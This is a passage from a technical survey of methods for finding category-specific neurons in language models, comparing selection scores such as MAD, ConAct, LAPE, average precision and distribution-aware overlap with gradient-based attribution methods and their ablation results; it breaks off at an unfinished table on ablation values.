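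Because MAD takes an absolute value, it also selects neurons that fire unusually rarely in a category. A neuron that fires at 10% of positions in weather items and 70% in the other topics scores 0.45 for weather, more than neuron A. Such a neuron may well carry information about weather, but zeroing it would change far more positions in the other topics than in weather items. A weather mask with many such neurons could therefore damage performance on topics other than weather.

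With only two categories, MAD cannot tell them apart, because a neuron's two firing probabilities are equally far from their average. Each neuron therefore gets the same score for both categories, and the two masks are identical. Dropping the absolute value avoids this.

The culture study introduced ConAct, short for contrastive activation margin, as an alternative to MAD. It assigns each neuron to the category in which it fires most often and scores it by its lead over the runner-up:

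$$\text{ConAct}(c) = \begin{cases} P_{(1)} - P_{(2)} & \text{if } c \text{ is the top category} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $P_{(1)}$ and $P_{(2)}$ are the neuron's highest and second-highest firing probabilities. A scores 0.40, C 0.25 and B 0.04, the same order as with MAD. The neuron that fires at 60% in weather and 58% in sport ranks above C with MAD, because its deviation from the mean is 0.28, but its ConAct margin is only 0.02. ConAct therefore gives low scores to neurons that two categories share, and it never selects a neuron for firing rarely.

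Zhao and colleagues proposed the margin because many neurons' firing probabilities vary widely between cultures. In Qwen2.5-VL, the standard deviation across cultures exceeded the mean for 12% of neurons. For such neurons, a large deviation from the mean might reflect general variability rather than a preference for one culture. The researchers predicted that ConAct would do better than MAD in models with many of these neurons.

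The results fit the prediction, although the differences are modest. In Qwen2.5-VL, zeroing the neurons ConAct selected for a culture lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on that culture and 0.6 points on the others, compared with 4.6 and 1.3 points for MAD. In LLaVA-v1.6, zeroing the neurons chosen by either method had little effect. The emotion study by Zhao and colleagues also found that MAD and ConAct performed much better than LAP and LAPE.

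ConAct depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the categories. If the researcher split weather into storms and forecasts, neuron A might fire at about 60% of positions in both, and its margin would fall from 0.40 to nearly zero even though it would be just as selective for weather as before. MAD is less sensitive to such a split because it averages over all the categories. The culture study partly dealt with this by merging some related groups, such as the Indian language communities, before scoring.

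### Average precision

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) treated each neuron as a simple detector for a language. For each text, they averaged the neuron's activation over all tokens and used that average, rather than how often the neuron fired, as the detector's score. They then checked how well the scores separated texts in the target language from all other texts.

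The measure they used is average precision. The researcher sorts the texts from the highest score to the lowest and goes down the list. At each text in the target category, the precision is the share of texts so far that belong to the category:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i \in \text{target}} \frac{\text{target texts ranked at or above } i}{\text{all texts ranked at or above } i}$$

where $N_+$ is the number of target texts. Suppose there are six news items and the two weather reports come out in first and third place. The precision is 1 at the first report and 2/3 at the other, so the neuron's average precision is 0.83. A neuron that puts all the weather reports at the top scores 1.

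Average precision uses only the order of the texts, so the sign and size of the activations don't matter. A neuron that averages −0.10 on every weather report and −0.12 on everything else would get a perfect score. Neuron B, which fires rarely but more often in weather reports, could also do well. However, a perfect score may reflect a difference too small to affect the model's output.

Kojima and colleagues used 500 texts in each of six languages. A neuron with no preference would score about 0.17, because one sixth of the texts are in the target language. A neuron whose activation is always lower on target-language texts than on the others would score about 0.09. They expected neurons at both ends of the ranking to matter, so their mask for each language combined the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest.

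They tested this choice by fixing the neurons at values typical of the target language and letting the model generate text freely. The 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model produced text in the target language 12% of the time without intervention, 55% with the top 1,000 neurons fixed, 60% with the bottom 1,000, and 93% with both. Selecting only for high activity would miss half of these neurons. The figures were much lower in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but fixing both groups still worked best.

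The masks for any two languages shared less than 5% of their neurons. The scoring method probably contributed to this. If a neuron responded equally to Chinese and Japanese, texts in both languages would rank together at the top of its list, and its average precision for either language would be only about 0.5. Comparisons with other studies also need care because Kojima and colleagues defined neurons more broadly. They counted 1.36 million neurons in the same LLaMA-2 model in which Tang and colleagues counted 352,000.

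### The language experiments behind LAPE

Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens for each of seven languages and selected 1% of the neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, about 23,000. Because a neuron could be assigned to several languages, the seven language masks contain about 34,500 entries in total, an average of 1.5 languages per selected neuron.

In their main test, they zeroed the neurons for one language at a time and measured the change in perplexity on a million tokens in every language. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower values mean better predictions. The test text came from Wikipedia and was too recent to have been in the models' training data. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the large increases occurred mainly when the zeroed neurons and the test text belonged to the same language. The same pattern appeared in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

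The other selectors in the comparison did worse. Tang and colleagues tried LAP, which counts a neuron as language-specific if it fires on more than 95% of tokens, and found no clear pattern. They also computed the entropy from average activations instead of firing probabilities, but zeroing the neurons selected this way did more damage to other languages. For example, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also disrupted Spanish.

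The separation was less clear when the model wrote its own answers. Tang and colleagues translated a set of open-ended questions into six languages and had GPT-4 grade the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the grades without intervention and how much each intervention changed them.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
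|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | **−1.84** | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | **−1.69** | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | **−1.50** | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | **−0.96** | −0.57 | −0.12 |
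| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | **−1.32** | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | **−1.02** |

The table's columns support the idea of language-specific neurons, because each language was hurt most by zeroing its own neurons. The rows are less convincing. Zeroing the Spanish neurons hurt French slightly more than Spanish, and zeroing the Japanese neurons hurt Chinese slightly more than Japanese. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons hurt French and Spanish about as much as Vietnamese.

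Masking the neurons selected for one language lowered that language's grade by 1.4 points on average and each other language's by 0.6. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect on average, so removing neurons doesn't by itself explain the losses in other languages. Some of the selected neurons evidently affect several languages, and only part of this overlap is between related languages.

Two differences between the tests may explain why the perplexity grid looked cleaner. Perplexity scores each prediction on text that a person wrote, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions, whereas one wrong word in an open-ended answer can lead to others. The perplexity test also used Wikipedia text, as the recording step did.

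The English mask had only 836 neurons, while the masks for the other languages each had between about 5,000 and 6,200. Tang and colleagues suggested that LLaMA-2 needs fewer dedicated neurons for English because English makes up about 90% of its training data. The selector could also have missed English neurons whose selectivity doesn't show up in firing probabilities.

### Comparing whole distributions

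*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a selector that compares all the values a neuron takes in each language, including negative ones, instead of counting how often the value is above zero.

For each neuron and language, the method builds a histogram of the gate values across tokens. It then computes the overlap coefficient for every pair of languages:

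$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\!\left(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\right) dv$$

where $p_k(v)$ is the density of the neuron's values in language $k$. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Suppose a neuron's values fall into three bins. In French texts, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, and in Chinese texts they are 70%, 20% and 10%. The smaller shares are 10%, 20% and 10%, so the overlap is 0.4.

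The method next splits the languages into two groups and tries to minimize the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other. If that overlap is below a threshold, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the languages in the smaller group. A neuron assigned to one language is a single-language neuron, and one assigned to several is a multi-language neuron. This grouping solves the assignment problem that LAPE leaves open. The rule suits the study's seven languages, but with an even number of categories the two groups can be the same size, which makes the choice between them arbitrary.

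With a threshold of 0.40, the method selected 2,972 single-language and 654 multi-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tested the single-language neurons by replacing each one's activation with its average over the other languages. They measured the damage as the rise in the model's average loss per token. This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.69 means that perplexity doubles.

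| Language | LAPE: neurons | LAPE: rise in loss | Distribution-aware: neurons | Distribution-aware: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 |

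Averaged over the seven languages, the new method did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as LAPE. The average loss in the other languages rose by only 0.006. The advantage also held on tasks with right and wrong answers. On a multilingual reading test, patching the new method's neurons lowered accuracy in the target language by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE, and barely changed accuracy in the other languages.

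The largest contrast is in English, where LAPE's 61 neurons had practically no effect. In the three models examined, 63% to 72% of the English neurons found by the new method had a negative average value on English text. Many of them take higher values in every other language, so a selector based on frequent firing in English will miss them. This could also explain why the English mask in the earlier study was small, although nobody has run the comparison on the LLaMA-2 model used there.

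For Chinese, by contrast, the new method found only 27 specific neurons, and patching them had no effect. Another 376 neurons belonged to groups that include Chinese, mostly the pair of Chinese and Japanese. Patching the 232 neurons for that pair raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Tang and colleagues had found a similar connection, but LAPE places such neurons in two separate masks without showing that they form a group.

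The factor of 4.9 depends on the intervention. When the researchers set the neurons to zero instead, loss rose by an average of 0.37 for the new method and 0.41 for LAPE. Since LAPE's masks are larger, the new method still did more damage per neuron, but only by a factor of about 2.4. The English effect almost disappeared (0.011), because these neurons' average values in English are already close to zero. Moving unselected neurons by equally large amounts did little, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the damage.

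Comparing the two selections gives stronger support for the new method. Only 989 neurons were in both LAPE's mask and the set of single-language neurons. Ablating the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected, more than three quarters of its choices, raised the target language's loss by just 0.10 on average. Ablating the 1,983 that only the new method selected raised it by 0.30, with about a fifth as much damage to other languages.

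*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also tested selection on the product of the gate and up branches. In both of its main models, this product was positive at almost exactly half of all positions in every layer, as one would expect if its sign is arbitrary. How often the product is positive therefore gives LAPE little information for telling neurons apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE's selectivity, measured as damage to the target language divided by damage to the others, fell from 22.8 to 4.5, while the new method's fell from 274 to 194. The exact ratios are fragile because they divide by losses of a few thousandths, but LAPE lost a much larger share of its selectivity.

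The overlap coefficient can be replaced by other measures that compare the shapes of distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which picked nearly the same neurons. Measures that also depend on the scale of the activations did worse, because they favoured neurons with a large variance. The study's baselines were LAPE and a variant of it, both of which use firing probabilities. Average precision, which also takes negative values into account, would have been a harder test.

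### How budgets and thresholds change the mask

A selector that takes a fixed number of top-ranked neurons returns a mask even if no neuron is specific to the category. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, when they applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English. The standard settings gave masks of very different sizes, so they took about 400 neurons for every language. For C# and Java, which resemble several other programming languages, they couldn't find neurons whose removal left performance on the other languages intact.

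Selecting the same number of neurons for every category makes it easier to compare the damage from different masks, but it forces weak candidates into some of them. A fixed cut-off lets the number of neurons vary, so one category may show more damage simply because its mask is larger. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan but only about 380 for Swedish. Dividing the damage by the number of neurons only partly corrects for mask size, since the neurons at the top of a ranking usually have more effect than those further down.

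LAPE has two cut-offs, which exclude different neurons. Raising the threshold for firing probability removes neurons that are selective but often silent. Keeping fewer of the neurons with the lowest entropy removes those that several categories share. Kargaran and colleagues describe the method as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Because the firing threshold is a percentile, its value changes from model to model. It was 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a neuron that fires at 54% of positions would pass in CodeLlama but not in Llama.

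A variant of LAPE, used as a baseline in the distribution-aware study, replaces the hard threshold with a gradual penalty. It subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest firing probability from the entropy, and lower scores are still better. With the multiplier used for Llama-3.1-8B (0.341), neurons A, B and C in the news example score 0.88, 1.07 and 1.05. This breaks the tie between A and B, but C, which fires almost everywhere, now ranks ahead of B.

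Selecting more neurons generally makes an intervention stronger and less specific. When Tang and colleagues raised the share of selected neurons from zero to 10% and zeroed those for French, French perplexity kept rising, and the other language harmed was mainly Spanish. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.5% in their emotion study because larger masks increasingly affected other emotions. With the distribution-aware selector in the smaller model SmolLM3-3B, selectivity fell from 146 to 69 as the number of selected neurons rose from 3,885 to 12,444. LAPE's selectivity was 10 or less at the same neuron counts, so the choice of selector mattered more there than the number of neurons selected.

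The best share of neurons to select also depends on the mask's purpose. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a different language from the question by suppressing the neurons for one language and boosting those for the other. Their success rate rose from 42% with 1% of neurons to 55% with 5%. Including some neurons with broader functions may be acceptable when the goal is to control the output, but it weakens the evidence for a claim that certain neurons belong to one task.

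Finally, the result depends on which categories the researcher compares. All the scores except LAP are relative, and Tang and colleagues point out that LAPE can't identify language-specific neurons from one language alone. LAPE finds few useful English neurons when the alternatives are French, Chinese and other human languages. When Kargaran and colleagues compared English with programming languages instead, they found neurons whose removal harmed performance in English but had little effect on code. Some of those neurons may respond to ordinary prose in any human language, and a comparison with code alone can't rule that out.

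## Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

The selectors in the previous section rank neurons by their activity, but a neuron can be highly selective and still have little effect on the model's answers. Huo and colleagues found this in two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. They used LAPE to find neurons specific to five kinds of image, then zeroed the neurons for each kind and asked the models questions about images of that kind.

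| Kind of image | LLaVA-NeXT: score before → after | LLaVA-NeXT: change in final hidden state | InstructBLIP: score before → after | InstructBLIP: change in final hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common scenes | 74.9 → 73.5 | 17% | 66.1 → 68.6 | 8% |
| Medical | 34.4 → 34.5 | 31% | 28.1 → 30.9 | 25% |
| Driving | 20.6 → 24.2 | 36% | 20.6 → 18.0 | 13% |
| Satellite | 42.5 → 38.5 | 50% | 34.7 → 33.6 | 27% |
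| Documents | 59.2 → 57.0 | 47% | 24.0 → 23.8 | 29% |

Six of the ten scores fell, by at most 4.0 points, and four rose. Yet the final hidden state, the vector that the model converts into token scores, changed by up to 50%. In LLaVA-NeXT, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed it about half to two thirds as much.

Huo and colleagues conclude that the models don't make full use of the specialised information. The hidden state may instead have changed mostly in directions that have little influence on which answer scores highest. The accuracy test also had no random-neuron control, so even the falls in accuracy may not be due to the neurons' specialisation. The rise in accuracy on driving scenes in LLaVA-NeXT probably isn't due to the neurons at all. Zeroing only the 13 driving neurons in the module between the image encoder and the language model gave the same rise, although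 it left the final hidden state unchanged to the precision reported.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

An attribution score estimates how much a neuron contributes to a chosen output. The researcher first picks a number $M$ that measures the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient $\partial M/\partial a_j$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with the activation of neuron $j$. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives this gradient for every neuron at once. The simplest score multiplies it by the activation:

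$$A_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} \approx M(a_j) - M(0)$$

where $M(0)$ is the value of $M$ with the neuron at zero. The score is therefore a first-order estimate of the damage from zero ablation. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses it because more exact methods are too expensive for scoring every neuron in a model with billions of parameters.

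Suppose one neuron in the news example has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.001, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2. The first is eight times as active, but its score is 0.004, compared with 0.1 for the second. Zeroing the second neuron should lower the log-probability of "weather" by about 0.1, which reduces its probability by about 10%.

This score also avoids two difficulties with firing probabilities. Reversing the arbitrary sign of a neuron's product also reverses the sign of its gradient, so the score stays the same. The score is also the same whether it is computed from the gate or the product. By the chain rule, the gate's gradient is the up value times the product's gradient, so the gate times its gradient equals the product times its gradient.

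To estimate the effect of patching, the researcher replaces the activation with a difference:

$$A_j = (a_{\text{target}} - a_{\text{source}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_{\text{target}}$ is the activation on the item under study and $a_{\text{source}}$ is the activation on a different input. This method is called attribution patching, and it reduces to the first formula when $a_{\text{source}}$ is zero. A neuron with an activation of 3.0 on a weather report and 2.9 on a sports story gets a low score, even if it has a large effect on the output for both.

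The main advantage of attribution patching is that it takes less computation than exact patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, while one backward pass estimates all the effects on a prompt. For 352,000 neurons and 100 prompts, exact patching takes 35.2 million runs, while attribution patching takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

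The choice of score greatly affects which neurons a study finds. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight scores by picking the top five neurons in each layer and looking for groups that recur across a million prompts. Groups found with activation times gradient covered 9.94% of prompts, compared with 6.31% for the gradient alone. All three scores based only on activations covered slightly less than the 2.91% covered by a baseline with shuffled neurons. Coverage measures only how regularly the groups recur, so it doesn't test whether they have a causal effect.

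### When the gradient misleads

A gradient describes only what happens near the neuron's current value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that amounts to the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $f$ by 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at $x = 1$, with a slope of 0.034. Activation times gradient would therefore recover only about 3% of the true effect, a problem called saturation.

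Integrated gradients, a method that *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to score neurons, averages the slope along the path from a baseline to the actual value. With a baseline of zero, the score is

$$\text{IG}_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha a_j)}{\partial a_j}\,d\alpha$$

The exact integral gives 0.993 in the example. In practice, researchers average the slope over a limited number of steps, each needing its own backward pass. If they take the slope at the end of each step, 10 steps give 0.77 and 16 steps give 0.85.

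Saturation also occurs in attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to its inputs has almost no effect, even if a large change would redirect it. *AtP* (2024) found that this caused attribution patching to miss many important queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens a head reads from. The method could also miss an MLP neuron that works by changing where a later head attends.

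The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated and true effects of connections between a model's components. The estimates explained 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large on average.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked the estimates in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution. Most of the error came from the way later layers respond to the change, so Zhang and Wang added a term for the curvature of $M$. This greatly reduced the error for attention heads and for neurons read before the activation function.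 For neurons read after it, the gain was only 2% to 7%, which they explain by a nearly linear response.

Relevance propagation changes the backward pass. Arora and colleagues use a version called RelP, which treats attention weights, the scaling factor in normalisation and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants. This helps when SiLU's slope is near zero. At a gate input of about −1.28, for example, SiLU outputs −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give earlier neurons no credit for anything that passes through the gate. RelP holds the sigmoid at 0.22, which lets the credit through. RelP also halves the credit at each multiplication, such as the product of the gate and up branches, because giving both factors full credit would count the product twice.

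RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the same study, and it found better sets of neurons in almost every comparison. Arora and colleagues use the modified rules only for scoring and test the chosen neurons in the original model.

### Removing neurons one at a time

Direct ablation involves no approximation, but the effect of a single neuron may be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated individual neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss on its reasoning text. The median effect was 0.000024, smaller than the shift of about 0.0001 caused by a change the size of a rounding error. Neuron rankings from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.06. The correlation rose to 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

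Mishra also found that neurons' individual effects don't sum to their effect as a group. Ablating a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 90% of cases, but the members' individual effects summed to a negative number in all 50 groups. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. Since the individual effects are below the measurement floor, a small rounding bias could also contribute to the negative sums. A few neurons could also have large effects even though the median effect is tiny.

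The choice of $M$ can be just as important. In reasoning models, the reasoning text usually contains the answer, so the final answer tokens are trivial to predict and there is almost no loss to attribute. Mishra removed attention heads from two small models and found that choosing the heads by this loss left accuracy 28 and 32 points lower than choosing them by the loss on the reasoning text.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain et al., 2026) tested whether ablation and selectivity pick out the same units. The models had to copy a domain name or an IP address from a short record. The study's "neurons" are single dimensions of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons. It ranked them first by the drop in the correct answer's log-probability after ablation, and then separately by information gain, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether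 the prompt is a retrieval task.

The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of five models. In three models the top neurons were different dimensions of the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads. Agreement on first place is a strict test, because two rankings can share most of their top neurons but order them differently. But in Qwen3-8B, the neuron with the largest ablation effect was also no better than a random one at detecting the task. Causal importance and selectivity are therefore separate properties, at least for these neurons.

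### CRANE: selecting language neurons by relevance

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used relevance propagation to look for English, Chinese and Vietnamese neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each text, they add up a neuron's relevance to the output over all tokens. This gives every neuron a distribution of relevance values $R$ for each language, and they score it by its kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(R-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

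where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme values. Le and Li normalise it within each layer and look for neurons above a threshold in the target language and low in the other two.

This rule favours neurons that contribute occasionally over those that contribute steadily. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on every second text and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1. Multiplying all the relevance values by a thousand would change neither figure. Le and Li start from a measure of contribution but, like LAPE, ignore its size when selecting neurons.

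They then zero each mask and test the model on multiple-choice questions in each language. Their summary measure, LangSpec-F1, combines two quantities:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \max_{\ell' \neq \ell} \Delta_{\ell'}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $R$ is recall, $S_\ell$ is the normal accuracy in the target language $\ell$, and $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy, with any rise counted as zero. (The original formula also has a small constant to prevent division by zero.) $P$ is high when accuracy drops much more in the target language than in any other, and $R$ is high when the target language loses most of its accuracy. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the target language in bold.

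| Mask | English (normally 45.8%) | Chinese (34.7%) | Vietnamese (37.2%) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | **0.0** | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | +0.1 | **−0.6** | +0.6 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | −0.3 | −0.9 | **+1.1** | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | **−11.0** | −6.7 | −9.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | −2.1 | **−1.6** | −3.8 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | −10.6 | −6.5 | **−14.9** | 0.475 |
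| Random, "English" | **−3.3** | −2.9 | −0.4 | 0.127 |
| Random, "Chinese" | −2.0 | **−3.1** | −1.2 | 0.153 |
| Random, "Vietnamese" | −0.9 | −2.0 | **−1.2** | 0.060 |

The LAPE masks did less damage than the random masks. Since the random masks have no real target language, their scores indicate that LangSpec-F1 can reach about 0.15 by chance. CRANE's English and Vietnamese masks score well above that level, but its Chinese mask does not, and that mask reduced performance in Vietnamese more than in Chinese.

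Even the successful masks are only weakly specific. CRANE's Vietnamese mask lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly as much as the English mask did. The English mask lowered accuracy in both English and Vietnamese by about 24% of its normal level. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it.

The benchmarks also leave little room for accuracy to fall. All three use four-option questions, so guessing gives 25%, and the model's normal accuracy in Chinese is less than 10 points above this. Even a perfect mask that reduced Chinese to guessing and left the other languages intact would score only 0.44.

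The ranking changed when the model wrote free text and GPT-4o graded it. CRANE's Chinese mask scored 0.46 and its Vietnamese mask only 0.13. Its English mask scored 0.53, but the random "English" mask scored 0.44. How well the method works in a given language therefore depends heavily on the test.

### Why LAPE succeeds in one study and fails in another

Tang and colleagues had found that masking a language's LAPE neurons mainly damages performance in that language, including in the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They mainly measured perplexity, which covers every token of a text, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only an option letter. Most LAPE neurons are in the first and last layers, and Tang and colleagues suggest that those in the last layers help turn the model's internal representation into words of a particular language. Those neurons could matter a great deal for writing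 Chinese but hardly at all for choosing an option letter.

Better perplexity does not always come with better accuracy. In Mishra's tests on one 7-billion-parameter model, the pruning choice with the lower accuracy had the better loss, although the accuracy difference was not statistically clear.

The measure can't be the whole explanation, because the LAPE masks also had little effect on free text in Le and Li's study. Setting LAPE's Chinese neurons to zero raised the grade for Chinese answers from 2.37 to 2.67. Tang and colleagues reported a large drop for Chinese answers, but in the 70-billion-parameter model, which started from a much higher grade. The smaller model's grade could still have fallen, since CRANE's Chinese mask lowered it to 1.47.

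Mask size may partly explain the difference. Tang and colleagues selected 95 neurons for English, 583 for Chinese and 836 for Vietnamese in the 7-billion-parameter model. Le and Li say that all their methods used the same budget, but they don't say how large it was. Their random masks lowered accuracy by up to 3.3 points, whereas Li and colleagues found that masking 100 random neurons had almost no effect in LLaMA-2 7B, so Le and Li's masks were probably much larger than 95 neurons. A LAPE mask of that size would include many weaker candidates, but using the original size would make the comparison unequal.

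LAPE can also put one neuron in several languages' masks, whereas CRANE looks for neurons that stand out in only one language. This could make LAPE's masks less specific, but it doesn't explain why they did so little damage. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) found that deactivating shared neurons along with the language-specific ones hurt performance in the target language more than deactivating the language-specific ones alone.

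For English, LAPE's weakness is probably real. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also found that LAPE's English neurons had little effect in a different model. Using them to switch the output to another language worked 1% of the time, compared with 75% for neurons with negative average values on English text. For the other languages, the evidence suggests that LAPE neurons help the model predict text in a language but may not be needed to answer questions in it, which is a narrower claim than Tang and colleagues made. Testing LAPE and CRANE masks of equal size on both perplexity and accuracy would help separate these explanations. CRANE's advantage doesn't prove that relevance is the better starting point, because CRANE also uses a new selection rule.

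### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

A negative attribution score means that the model should do better without the neuron. Most selection methods ignore such neurons, but Li and colleagues use both ends of the ranking, calling neurons with high positive scores "good" and those with strongly negative scores "bad".

Their scores are integrated gradients with 16 steps, and $M$ is the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. If $M$ were the correct option's probability over the whole vocabulary, a neuron that made the model more likely to output any option letter would look helpful, even if it didn't favour the correct one. Comparing only the four options largely removes this effect.

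The method sums each neuron's score over the three reshuffled versions of a question to guard against lucky answers. A large score in one version can still outweigh the other two, so a high sum doesn't guarantee that the neuron contributes consistently. The evaluation also uses a stricter measure, which counts a question as understood only if the model gets at least two versions right. A random guesser would pass 16% of the time, compared with 25% if each question were asked only once.

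Li and colleagues select neurons from just five questions per task. They keep the 5,000 highest and 5,000 lowest scores on each question, discard any neuron that is good on one question and bad on another, and add up the remaining scores. The final sets contain 100 good and 100 bad neurons. To damage performance, they zero good neurons and double bad ones, changing at most 100 neurons in total. To improve it, they do the reverse.

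In LLaMA-2 7B, the damaging intervention lowered accuracy by an average of 51% of its normal value over four tasks, which ranged from finding phrases to commonsense reasoning. Restricting it to good neurons lowered accuracy by 42%, and restricting it to bad ones lowered it by 45%. The improving intervention raised accuracy by 17%. Intervening on the 100 most active neurons had almost no effect, as Dai and colleagues had found for single facts.

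These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best mixture for each result. Some neurons affected all four tasks. After removing these, the researchers found that damaging one task's neurons mostly affected that task. The same neuron could help one task and hinder another, so "good" and "bad" describe a neuron's role in a particular task.

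### Tracing a circuit

A ranking doesn't show how the chosen neurons work together. Arora and colleagues also score the connections between neurons, which turns the list into a circuit. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the scores of the top five next tokens. They picked 23 of these that had informative automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

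Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. These results support the proposed roles, though the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and set the intervention strength separately for each group.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had a large effect on its own. It had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, and its automatic description refers to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled the neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. On most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Attribution can therefore find single neurons with a clear causal role, even if most neurons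 have effects too small to measure. But all 50 questions ask for a capital, so the experiment doesn't show that the neuron is specific to that task.

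## Switching neurons off: which value replaces the activation

A mask is only a list of candidates until the researcher switches its neurons off and measures the result. Nobody can literally take a neuron out of a running model, because the down-projection needs a number from each one. Ablation means writing some value $v$ in place of $a_j(x)$, the activation that neuron $j$ would normally take on input $x$. The neuron's contribution to the residual stream then changes by

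$$\bigl(v - a_j(x)\bigr)\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the neuron's row of the down-projection. The effect depends on how far $v$ is from the normal activation, as well as on what later layers do with the neuron's output. If the activation already equals $v$, nothing changes, however important the neuron is.

### What each value removes

One can split a neuron's activation into a constant part and a varying part:

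$$a_j(x) = \mu_j + \delta_j(x)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the neuron's average activation over the items of a task, and $\delta_j(x)$ is its deviation from that average on item $x$. Because $\mu_j$ is the same for every item, it carries no information about any particular one, but later layers may still depend on it.

| Method | Value written in | Question it answers | Removes the constant part? | Removes the variation between items? |
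|---|---|---|---|---|
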